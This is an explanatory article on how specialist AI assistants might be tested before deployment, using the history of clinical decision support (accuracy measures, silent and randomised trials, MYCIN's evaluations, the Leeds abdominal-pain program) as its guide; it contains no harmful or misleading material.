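# Testing specialist AI assistants before deployment: lessons from clinical decision support

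## Decision support in medicine and the ways to test it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk score about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. The programs come in four main forms, which differ in who starts the exchange and how easily the clinician can ignore the advice.

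A consultation program runs only when a doctor starts it. The doctor describes a case, and the program asks for further findings, then offers a diagnosis or a treatment. Alerting software runs automatically. When a doctor orders a drug, it checks the order against the patient's allergies or kidney function and interrupts the doctor with a warning if it finds a problem. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* distinguishes alerts that the user has to act on from alerts that merely appear. Clinicians who get too many useless alerts start ignoring them all, a problem known as alert fatigue.

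Risk-score software runs in the background, using measurements from the patient's record to calculate the probability of an event such as death within thirty days. The hospital decides how high the probability must be before the software alerts anyone. The newest form of decision support is a language model that comments on the clinician's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician finishes a key field in the record and moves on, the model checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow means advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red means a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

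### Assistants for researchers

A specialist assistant is an AI system that advises or works for experts in one field. Several large AI companies released assistants for scientists in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that searches literature and databases, plans experiments and analyses data. The model left preview in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates before a scientist sees the result. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduces an app that runs analyses and attaches the code behind each figure, while a second agent checks citations and calculations.

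OpenAI's evidence consists mostly of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scorable answers. On one task, predicting the function of unpublished RNA sequences, the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, but a scientist who does not yet have the answer may not know which of ten to pick. Anthropic relies on users' accounts. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported doing certain genetic analyses in roughly a tenth of the usual time, and his group checked the results independently. Google DeepMind cites its work with outside laboratories and says that users are responsible for decisions they make with the output. None of the three announcements includes a controlled comparison of scientists with and without the assistant.

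Medicine has long made that kind of comparison. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 registered trials of medical AI over more than two decades. Much as with a research assistant, the software advises, and an expert who cannot check everything decides and is responsible for the result. But a doctor sees many similar patients and often learns within weeks whether they recovered, whereas a researcher's question may be new and its answer years away. Medicine's record is therefore probably a better guide to how experts use advice, and to how far a good test result can be trusted in other settings, than to how accurate a research assistant will be.

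### Measures of accuracy

Suppose software estimates each surgical patient's risk of a wound infection and raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold. Here are invented counts for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop an infection.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 (true positives, TP) | 190 (false positives, FP) | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 760 (true negatives, TN) | 770 |
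| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity, the share of infections that the software caught: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without an infection whom it left alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 760 / 950 = 80%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 230 = 17%.

The same software can thus look good or bad depending on which measure a vendor reports. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows when the alarm goes off. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, so it fits the clinician's position better, but it also depends on how common the condition is. In a hospital where 200 of 1,000 patients get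 infections, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 true alarms and 160 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 50%.

All three figures change with the threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the area under a plot of sensitivity against (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold, and it equals a simple probability:

AUC = P(a random patient with the event has a higher score than a random patient without it)

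Suppose two infected patients have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three uninfected patients have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an infected patient with an uninfected one. The infected patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUC takes account of the order of the scores and nothing else. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies: among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. The crudest check is the ratio of observed to expected events:

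O:E = number of events observed / sum of the predicted probabilities

If the predictions for the 1,000 surgical patients add up to 100 infections and only 50 occur, O:E is 0.5 and the software overstates the risk twofold on average. Halving every prediction would correct this without changing the AUC.

Good figures on all of these still do not show that anyone should use the software, as Van Calster and colleagues insist, because none of them weighs one kind of error against the other. Their worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors who choose the more extensive operation at a risk of 10% or above are accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Net benefit builds that exchange rate in, with *t* for the threshold and *N* for the number of patients:

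Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX gave 414 true positives and 164 false positives at that threshold, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman the bigger operation would have a net benefit of 0.43. Although the model's AUC was 0.91, it added very little net benefit at this threshold in a group where about half the women had cancer.

### From stored cases to a trial

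A retrospective test runs the software on stored cases whose outcome is already known. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, built a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery. On a random fifth of their original images, it reached an AUC of 0.90. Such a result shows that the software can predict known outcomes in cases like those it was built from, but not whether it can do so elsewhere. A retrospective test can also overstate the performance of a model that uses information that would not have been available in time. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of a model meant for use before surgery, which must not rely on measurements taken during the operation.

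External validation tests whether a model's performance carries over to places that did not supply its development data. The testers, ideally independent of the developer, apply the model without refitting it. Riley and colleagues took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients from the western United States, and applied it to the 38,642 other patients in the same study. The AUC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths almost exactly matched the prediction, with an O:E of 1.01. But the model overestimated risk for patients with predictions above 20%, an error visible in a plot across the whole range of predictions but not in the overall ratio. This was a fairly easy test, since all the data came from a single study. Even a harder test usually relies on stored records, so it doesn't show how the model performs on live data.

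In a silent trial, the software runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people making decisions. When Kwong and colleagues ran one between August and December 2020, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model marked every kidney as obstructed, giving 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more right-sided obstructions, but adding age and side to the model only raised the AUC to 0.51. The main cause was a change in image format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG before feeding them in raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached an AUC above 0.9 in a second silent trial.

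A test on the original stored images probably could not have caught this. Still, the reference standard (the answer against which the team judged the model) was whether the child had surgery, so the model's output counted as correct only if it matched the surgeons' decision. Many silent trials check less than that. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all reported AUC and similar figures, but far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patients in the trial.

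A chatbot is harder to test in a silent trial because it produces nothing until somebody asks it a question. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a solution used in Singapore, where five nurses and five junior doctors finalised their decisions before putting their questions to the chatbot, then recorded whether its answers matched those decisions. A laboratory could test an AI research assistant the same way. A silent trial cannot show how people behave when the advice arrives before the decision.

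In supervised prospective use, clinicians see the output on new cases while somebody reviews what follows, usually on a small scale. For language models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed in advance, and other published frameworks place a similar stage before any large trial. Penda did something similar with an early version of AI Consult. Its quality team drew 100 cases at random and compared the notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes, scoring each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5. Of the 99 usable cases, 64 got a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The team also noticed many cases where clinicians had ignored correct and useful feedback, which a silent trial could not have shown because clinicians don't see the output in one.

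Finding no harmful outputs in 99 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). Penda has over 1,000 visits a day and clinicians used the tool in about 60% of them, so a 3% rate would mean about 18 harmful outputs a day. An audit also doesn't show what the clinicians would have done without the tool.

Testing whether the software itself makes a difference requires a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without it, so that only luck and the software can explain a difference between the groups. Trials of decision support often assign whole clinicians or clinics instead of single patients (a cluster-randomised trial), because clinicians can apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the comparison group. In the later Nairobi study, the share of visits that drew an initial red warning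 fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, as they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. If they had also treated the comparison patients, they would have avoided those mistakes there too, and the measured effect would have been smaller.

Randomised trials do not establish whether their results hold in other places or for later versions of the software. The second problem is acute for language models, whose makers replace them every few months. Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 such trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* and found that 81% were positive on their main measure. But *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* notes that generative systems have had almost no prospective evaluation.

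### What to count, and whose performance

Interpreting a positive trial requires knowing its main measure. A process measure records how people did the work, such as the rated quality of their notes, while an outcome measure records whether the work achieved its purpose, such as whether patients recovered. Decision support is meant to give clinicians better advice so that they make better decisions and their patients become healthier, but any of these steps can fail. In Nairobi, physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients of clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The tool may still have helped patients, since so few in either group remained unwell that a benefit would have been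 hard to detect.

Investigators often prefer process measures, or stand-ins for patient outcomes such as a blood test result, because they are quick and cheap. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18% of randomised diabetes trials used an outcome that matters to patients as their primary measure. People testing AI research assistants face the same temptation, because counting the hypotheses an assistant produces is much faster than learning whether they are true.

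Sensitivity and AUC normally measure the software alone, but patients are treated by a clinician using it, who may ignore good advice or accept bad advice against their own better judgement (automation bias). Accurate advice can also be less useful if it comes ten minutes later. Penda first considered running its checks when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but found that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back.

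In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that the software's task is often only a small part of what the clinician is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis from the software might still prompt a useful test, but a study that records only whether the doctor accepted the diagnosis would count it as purely harmful. They also warn against applying results from software in one role to software in another, such as from an assistant that answers questions to an alert that interrupts.

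Khan and colleagues argue that how much testing a system needs depends on its role. In their view, INTERNIST-1, an early consultation program, needed no randomised trial because it replaced a literature search that the doctor would have done anyway. Triage software does need one, because it selects which scans a professional will look at further, and an error can keep a patient from care. The exemption for INTERNIST-1 is debatable, since a bad literature search can also mislead a doctor, but the distinction is useful for AI research assistants. A scientist can still recheck citations that an agent has checked, whereas Co-Scientist's tournament is closer to triage because a hypothesis it ranks near the bottom may never reach a scientist.

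## MYCIN, which matched specialists and was never used on a ward

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A group at Stanford University began work on it in 1972, including the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who made the program the subject of his doctorate. It covered only blood infections at first and later meningitis, whereas INTERNIST-1 covered all of internal medicine. A doctor with a severely ill patient usually has to choose drugs a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism, so the drugs have to cover several possible bacteria. The group had found considerable evidence that doctors often chose badly.

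*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book on the project, describes an earlier plan for software that would monitor prescriptions and warn about poor ones. That would have required connecting three separate Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. MYCIN avoided this work by asking the doctor for the data. The shortcut was sensible for a research project, but it later became one of the main reasons MYCIN was never used on a ward.

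### Rules, goals and certainty factors

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasons from rules written with human specialists. It had about 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976) translates several into English in *Details of the Consultation System*. RULE037 applies to an organism not yet identified with certainty. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

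The program mostly worked through its rules in reverse, a method known as backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and looked up every rule whose conclusion could help establish that goal. The conditions of those rules then became new goals. To use RULE037, for example, it first had to find the organism's stain. When it reached a fact that only the doctor or the laboratory could supply, it displayed a question. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, or HOW to see how the program had reached an earlier conclusion.

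The strength attached to a rule was its certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1. Positive values supported the conclusion and negative ones counted against it. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, a positive factor would, if it were purely a matter of probability, approximate

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h | e) the probability after it. In other words, it is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a doctor thought an organism 20% likely and a test result raised that to 84%, the factor would be 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. Two rules that supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y* combined to *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). The program did not pursue conclusions that failed to get above 0.2, which kept the consultation shorter. Two rules worth 0.1 each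 would give only 0.19, so on their own they could not put Streptococcus on the list of suspects.

The authors later conceded that their justification of this arithmetic from probability theory was flawed. The specialists' numbers also mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The exact values seem to have mattered little in practice. When two members of the team varied the scale, the program's decisions on the meningitis test cases barely changed.

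In a typical consultation, the user typed answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the program then recommended drugs and doses. The number of questions grew as the team added rules.

### Three evaluations

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases and its own specialists were impressed. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, records a shared worry that such anecdotes would not be good enough. The team needed a reference standard, and decided to count MYCIN's advice as correct if experts with the same information approved of it. It rejected the two obvious alternatives, which were the organism that the laboratory eventually grew and the patient's recovery. If a program sensibly covers four likely bacteria and the culture grows a rare fifth that no expert expected, it's hard to call the advice wrong. Patients also die on the best available treatment and recover on poor treatment.

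In the first study, five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed 15 cases. Each ran one case on the computer and read printouts of the other 14. They approved of just under 75% of the program's advice, which the team found encouraging but low for an expert. The reviewers complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a typescript. They also knew they were judging a computer and seemed stricter with it than they would have been with a colleague. Because they worked where the program was built, their approval might have reflected local prescribing habits.

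In the second study, in the mid-1970s, five judges from Stanford and five from other centres assessed the advice using the patients' charts instead of typescripts. They were paid a little, and some took more than a year to return the forms. Approval was again about 75%, even though the team had improved the rules considerably since the first study. The judges still knew the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Nobody could tell whether the other 25% was due to bad advice, prejudice or ordinary disagreement among doctors.

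In the third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the team hid MYCIN's prescriptions among those of human prescribers. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The team ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, none of them connected with the project. The treatment the patients had actually received made up the tenth set of prescriptions.

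Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then wrote down their own choice for each case and rated the ten prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that a program had produced any of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist rated it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

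| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
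| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%, against a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty members. It led the best of them by two ratings out of 80, so it is fairer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. In all three cases where it failed to win a majority, it had recommended penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators preferred a combination of drugs.

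Five of the seven misses in the last column came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. Each prescriber could miss that case only once, so everyone who missed anything must have missed the tuberculosis, and the student must have made the other two errors. The two faculty members with the highest ratings both missed it, while the one with the lowest rating missed nothing, so approval by other specialists was evidently a poor guide to whether a prescription would work against the organism. Covering every organism is not a sufficient standard either, because a doctor can do that by prescribing many drugs. MYCIN missed nothing while prescribing fewer drugs than the patients' own doctors, who gave two or three in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

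All of these results come from the program working alone from a tidy summary. No doctor had to type in the answers while a patient waited, or decide whether to follow the advice.

### How often two experts agree

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reviewed the 800 ratings in a memo that *The Problem of Evaluation* draws on. He first checked whether each evaluator's ratings were consistent. In 15 ratings, an evaluator had rejected a prescription identical to his own. In another 22, an evaluator had rated the same treatment differently for different prescribers, perhaps because the doses differed, although evaluators had been told to ignore doses. These inconsistencies affected under 5% of the data.

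Disagreement between evaluators was a much bigger problem. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 won between three and five approvals out of eight, which is short of a two-thirds majority in either direction. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59% of the time. To see how low that is, note that the evaluators gave an acceptable rating 428 times out of 800, or 53.5%. Two people who approved that share of prescriptions at random would agree with a probability of

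0.535² + 0.465² = 0.50

so the specialists did only about nine percentage points better than chance.

Letsinger looked for a pattern in the evaluators' disagreement. Differences in strictness, which the team could have corrected by adjusting scores, explained almost none of it. The disagreement did not come from a few odd cases or prescribers either. He found slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much. The cases were unusually hard, and Yu and colleagues thought more routine ones would have produced more consensus.

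Disagreement on this scale pushes everyone's score towards the middle, which makes good and bad prescribers harder to tell apart. It also undermined the team's original target, which was for a majority of experts to approve of MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. The third study added human prescribers for comparison, and neither the faculty nor the patients' own doctors got above 70% on that measure. Letsinger also scored the evaluators against each other, wherever an evaluator's own choice matched one of the prescriptions on the list. Their average approval was 70%, and half of them scored higher than any of the ten prescribers. Even these scores may be too high, because evaluators could have read the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

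The researchers concluded that the 90% target may have been unrealistic. The 59% is not a strict ceiling, since a program that always picked the least controversial treatment could in theory win more approval than any individual expert. But a target that leading specialists would miss is not much use for deciding whether a program is ready. The remedy is to put human work through the same blinded rating. Without that comparison, MYCIN's 65% would have looked like a failure. Expert ratings of language-model advice need the same comparison, as do scientists' ratings of a research assistant's hypotheses.

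### What ten clean cases can show

MYCIN's record of no missed pathogens in ten cases sounds reassuring. Suppose that its true miss rate in cases like these was *p*. If the cases are independent, the probability of ten without a miss is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. By the usual convention, a rate remains plausible as long as it would produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the solution of

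(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.741

*p* = 0.259

The study was thus compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The true limit was probably a little higher, because viral meningitis usually has no treatable pathogen to miss and the selection rules allowed up to three viral cases. If there were three, only seven cases tested for misses, and the limit rises to 35%. The same limits apply to the three faculty members and the hospital doctors who also missed nothing.

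For *n* clean cases, taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of thumb behind the 3% limit for the 99 audited cases in Nairobi. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who boasted of operations without complications, for series of more than 30 cases. With ten cases it gives 30% instead of the exact 26%, but with 100 the two figures are nearly identical. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. After 20 analyses without an error, a research assistant could still have an error rate of 14%.

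The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those the program will be used on. MYCIN's ten test cases were deliberately hard, so its miss rate on ordinary patients could well have been lower. Yu and colleagues said their main limitation was the small number of cases, and explained that each evaluator already had 100 prescriptions to rate. They added that the program had done well on several hundred other cases, but gave no error counts for those.

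### Cases outside the program's scope

The three evaluations used only patients with the kinds of infection that MYCIN's rules covered. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tested the program on an impossible case. He reported in a working note, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), that it would accept amniotic fluid as the site of an infection even after the user had entered the patient as male. He thought the bug irrelevant in practice, since a doctor would know better. MYCIN's developers described his test as malicious but admitted they knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance. People without medical training, including one of the developers, had run into similar failures by accident.

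In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) described telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestine. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea, the patient would most likely die long before the course was finished. When told of bacteria missing from its lists, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN replied only that it did not recognise the response. That was arguably the safer failure, because the doctor could see that the program had no advice to give.

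McCarthy again expected the doctor to notice the problem and look elsewhere for a way to treat the diarrhoea. That is reasonable to expect of a specialist, but Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN for doctors with limited experience of particular infections, who are the least likely to spot a subtler mistake of the same kind. To find out how a program behaves at the edge of its intended use, testers have to give it cases it should refuse.

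### Nine steps to release

The team drew on its three studies, and on an earlier discussion by Shortliffe and Davis, to set out how an expert system should get from an idea to general use:

1. Design the system, and state its long-range goals and how to measure success.
2. Build a prototype to show that the approach is feasible.
3. Run informal test cases and revise the system with feedback from experts and users.
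4. Formally evaluate the quality of its advice.
5. Formally evaluate whether the intended users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period at one site.
7. Study its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Adapt the program for wide distribution.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updates.

MYCIN completed step 4 and stopped there, which was further than most systems of its day got. The authors thought that many never got past step 3, and they knew of essentially none that had been formally evaluated at step 5.

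This order helps developers work out why users reject a system. If tests have already shown that its advice is good, the developers can look for the cause in the typing, the wording or the delays. This reasoning depends on how strong the test at step 4 is, though. After a test of ten cases, users might still reject a program because they have noticed errors that the test was too small to find.

Step 7 is the weakest part by later standards. The authors suggested comparing measurements from before and after a system's introduction, which cannot separate its effect from other changes over the same period. They proposed studying efficiency, cost, acceptability and the effect on the task, but did not mention patients' health. Their advice on maintenance was more demanding. Because new rules could interact with old ones and spoil previously good advice, they recommended keeping a library of past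 cases and rerunning all of them after every change. Developers of assistants built on language models have at least as much reason to do this, since replacing the model can change every answer.

### Why the ward test never took place

The team had intended from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they didn't because they believed doctors would find it unacceptable, for reasons that had nothing to do with the quality of its advice. The program was fully working, and a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort.

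Phoning a specialist was easier than using MYCIN. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to dozens of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The team considered linking MYCIN to those machines but decided against it, partly because they lacked the resources and partly because MYCIN ran on a shared research computer that could not have offered a reliable service. When that computer was busy, a consultation could take between 30 minutes and an hour.

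MYCIN also controlled the conversation. The team had chosen backward chaining largely because it let the program ask narrow questions that could be answered in a word or two, so the software would not have to understand free English. As a result, a doctor who already knew the crucial fact could not volunteer it and had to wait for the right question. An attempt to let doctors volunteer information never worked well enough to include. The team also did not think that most doctors felt a need for help. Doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, despite evidence of their mistakes.

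Other obstacles had little to do with users. Two of the project's infectious disease specialists, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, while agencies that funded research did not want to support both the medicine and the computer science. The researchers had become more interested in the flaws of MYCIN's design than in installing the program. In late 1978 they stopped developing it and kept it for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years its knowledge was badly out of date, because new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

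The team never gave doctors the chance to accept or reject MYCIN, so its expectation that they would reject it was an informed guess. The published account also doesn't show whether better terminals would have been enough without money and specialists to maintain the rules.

The writings of MYCIN's developers give little support to the common explanation that fear of lawsuits kept it out of hospitals. *The Doctor Program That Outperformed Doctors*, a web page on the program's history, attributes its absence to concerns over liability and trust. Yu and colleagues included legal implications among the questions still to be answered, along with cost and the effect on patients. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions liability as a reason why a program must explain itself, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. When the developers listed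 what had kept them from a ward test, they did not include liability. The experts McCarthy asked about selling MYCIN to doctors did not mention it either. Some of them wanted a way to keep its knowledge current, and others thought it unusable because it could not detect its own limits. Legal worries may have played some part, but the people who made the decision did not say so.

### From consultation to critique

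The group chose its next medical project, ONCOCIN, to avoid these obstacles. ONCOCIN helped doctors treat cancer patients in chemotherapy trials. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981) explains that each trial had a written protocol, often 40 to 60 pages long, and that a large centre might have 30 to 60 of them in use. No doctor could remember them all, so doctors clearly needed help. Most of the knowledge was also already written down, so the programmers did not have to extract it from specialists rule by rule.

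Stanford's oncology clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in May 1981. Doctors already recorded each visit on a paper form, and the program replaced it with a similar form on a screen. They could fill in most of it in any order, using a special pad of 21 keys, while the program worked out a recommendation in the background. Filling in the form took five to seven minutes. The team later made the system more attractive by adding a printer that produced the visit notes, so doctors didn't have to dictate them.

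Doctors using the program in the clinic ran into problems that a test on stored cases could hardly have found. They disliked the program interrupting them with extra questions, so the team moved those questions later in the form. They also disliked having to justify trivial dose changes, such as rounding to fit the available pill size, so the team's oncologists defined a range for each drug within which the program would accept a change without comment.

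The next version the group was working on went further and reversed the order of the consultation. The doctor would state a treatment plan first, and the program would interrupt only if it judged the plan significantly worse than its own. AI Consult in Nairobi works in much the same order, as the clinician writes first and the model then comments. This approach takes less of the doctor's time than MYCIN did, and the doctor has to think about the case before seeing any advice. But the developers have to decide how much worse a plan must be to justify an interruption, and ONCOCIN's first version had set that threshold too low for pill sizes.

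## Narrow and general diagnosis programs

While the Stanford group was writing rules for infections, two other teams were building diagnosis programs of very different scope. In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues wrote a program for a single complaint, acute abdominal pain (pain that had begun within the past week). At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to cover all of internal medicine with INTERNIST-1.

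### Bayes' rule on a short list

The Leeds program chose among seven diagnoses. Six were diseases, such as appendicitis and an inflamed gall bladder. The seventh was non-specific abdominal pain, the label for patients in whom nobody found a cause that needed surgery. The team counted how often real patients with each diagnosis had each symptom, and the program combined the counts using Bayes' rule. For a disease D and symptoms s₁ to sₙ:

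P(D | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(D) × P(s₁ | D) × … × P(sₙ | D) / (the sum of the same product over every disease on the list)

Here is a simplified example with only two diagnoses. Among Leeds patients with either appendicitis or non-specific pain, 36% had appendicitis. Suppose that pain moves to the lower right of the abdomen in 70% of appendicitis patients and 20% of the others, and that 60% and 20% respectively have guarding (tensed abdominal muscles). These symptom rates are invented. For a patient with both symptoms, the products are

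appendicitis: 0.36 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1512

non-specific pain: 0.64 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0256

so the probability of appendicitis is 0.1512 / 0.1768, or 86%.

Multiplying the rates treats the symptoms as independent among patients with the same disease. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, call this "Simple Bayes" and note that most diagnostic programs relied on it. The assumption is false, since a patient with tensed muscles is usually tender as well, and the program then counts nearly the same evidence twice. This seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly in practice. The source of the numbers mattered more. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program did significantly worse when the Leeds team replaced its counts with clinicians' own estimates. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 used specialists' estimates.

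The probabilities the formula gives to the diseases on the list always add up to 100%. A patient with a ruptured spleen, which is not on the list, would still get a set of probabilities, all for the wrong diseases. A short list is therefore safe only if nearly every patient has one of the diseases on it.

### The 1971 test

Between January and December 1971, the team ran the program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds, and published the results the next year. The team entered the findings that the registrar (a surgeon in training) had recorded on first seeing each patient. It did not show the surgeons the program's output, so this was an early silent trial. The reference standard was the final diagnosis, which surgeons in most cases made during an operation.

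The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%, often after several more hours, when the symptoms had become clearer. Clinicians mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis 27 times, compared with six times for the program. Only eight patients had a condition that was not on the list. The team counted all eight as errors, along with two patients whose findings the doctors could not agree on. Excluding these ten would have raised the program's accuracy to 94.9%.

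The surgeons also improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the proportion of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of supplying the computer with findings. If so, some of the benefit of such a system does not depend on the quality of its advice.

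### Forms, feedback and the computer

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a study of the program in eight English hospitals, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases during a baseline period and 65.3% after the computers arrived. The proportion of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and the rate of operations that found nothing needing surgery fell by almost half. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

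Besides the computer, the doctors had a structured form for recording each patient's symptoms, and some got feedback on how often they had been right. To separate the effects, Adams and colleagues gave different combinations of these to groups of doctors at four of the hospitals.

| Support | Correct initial diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
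| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more at every hospital |

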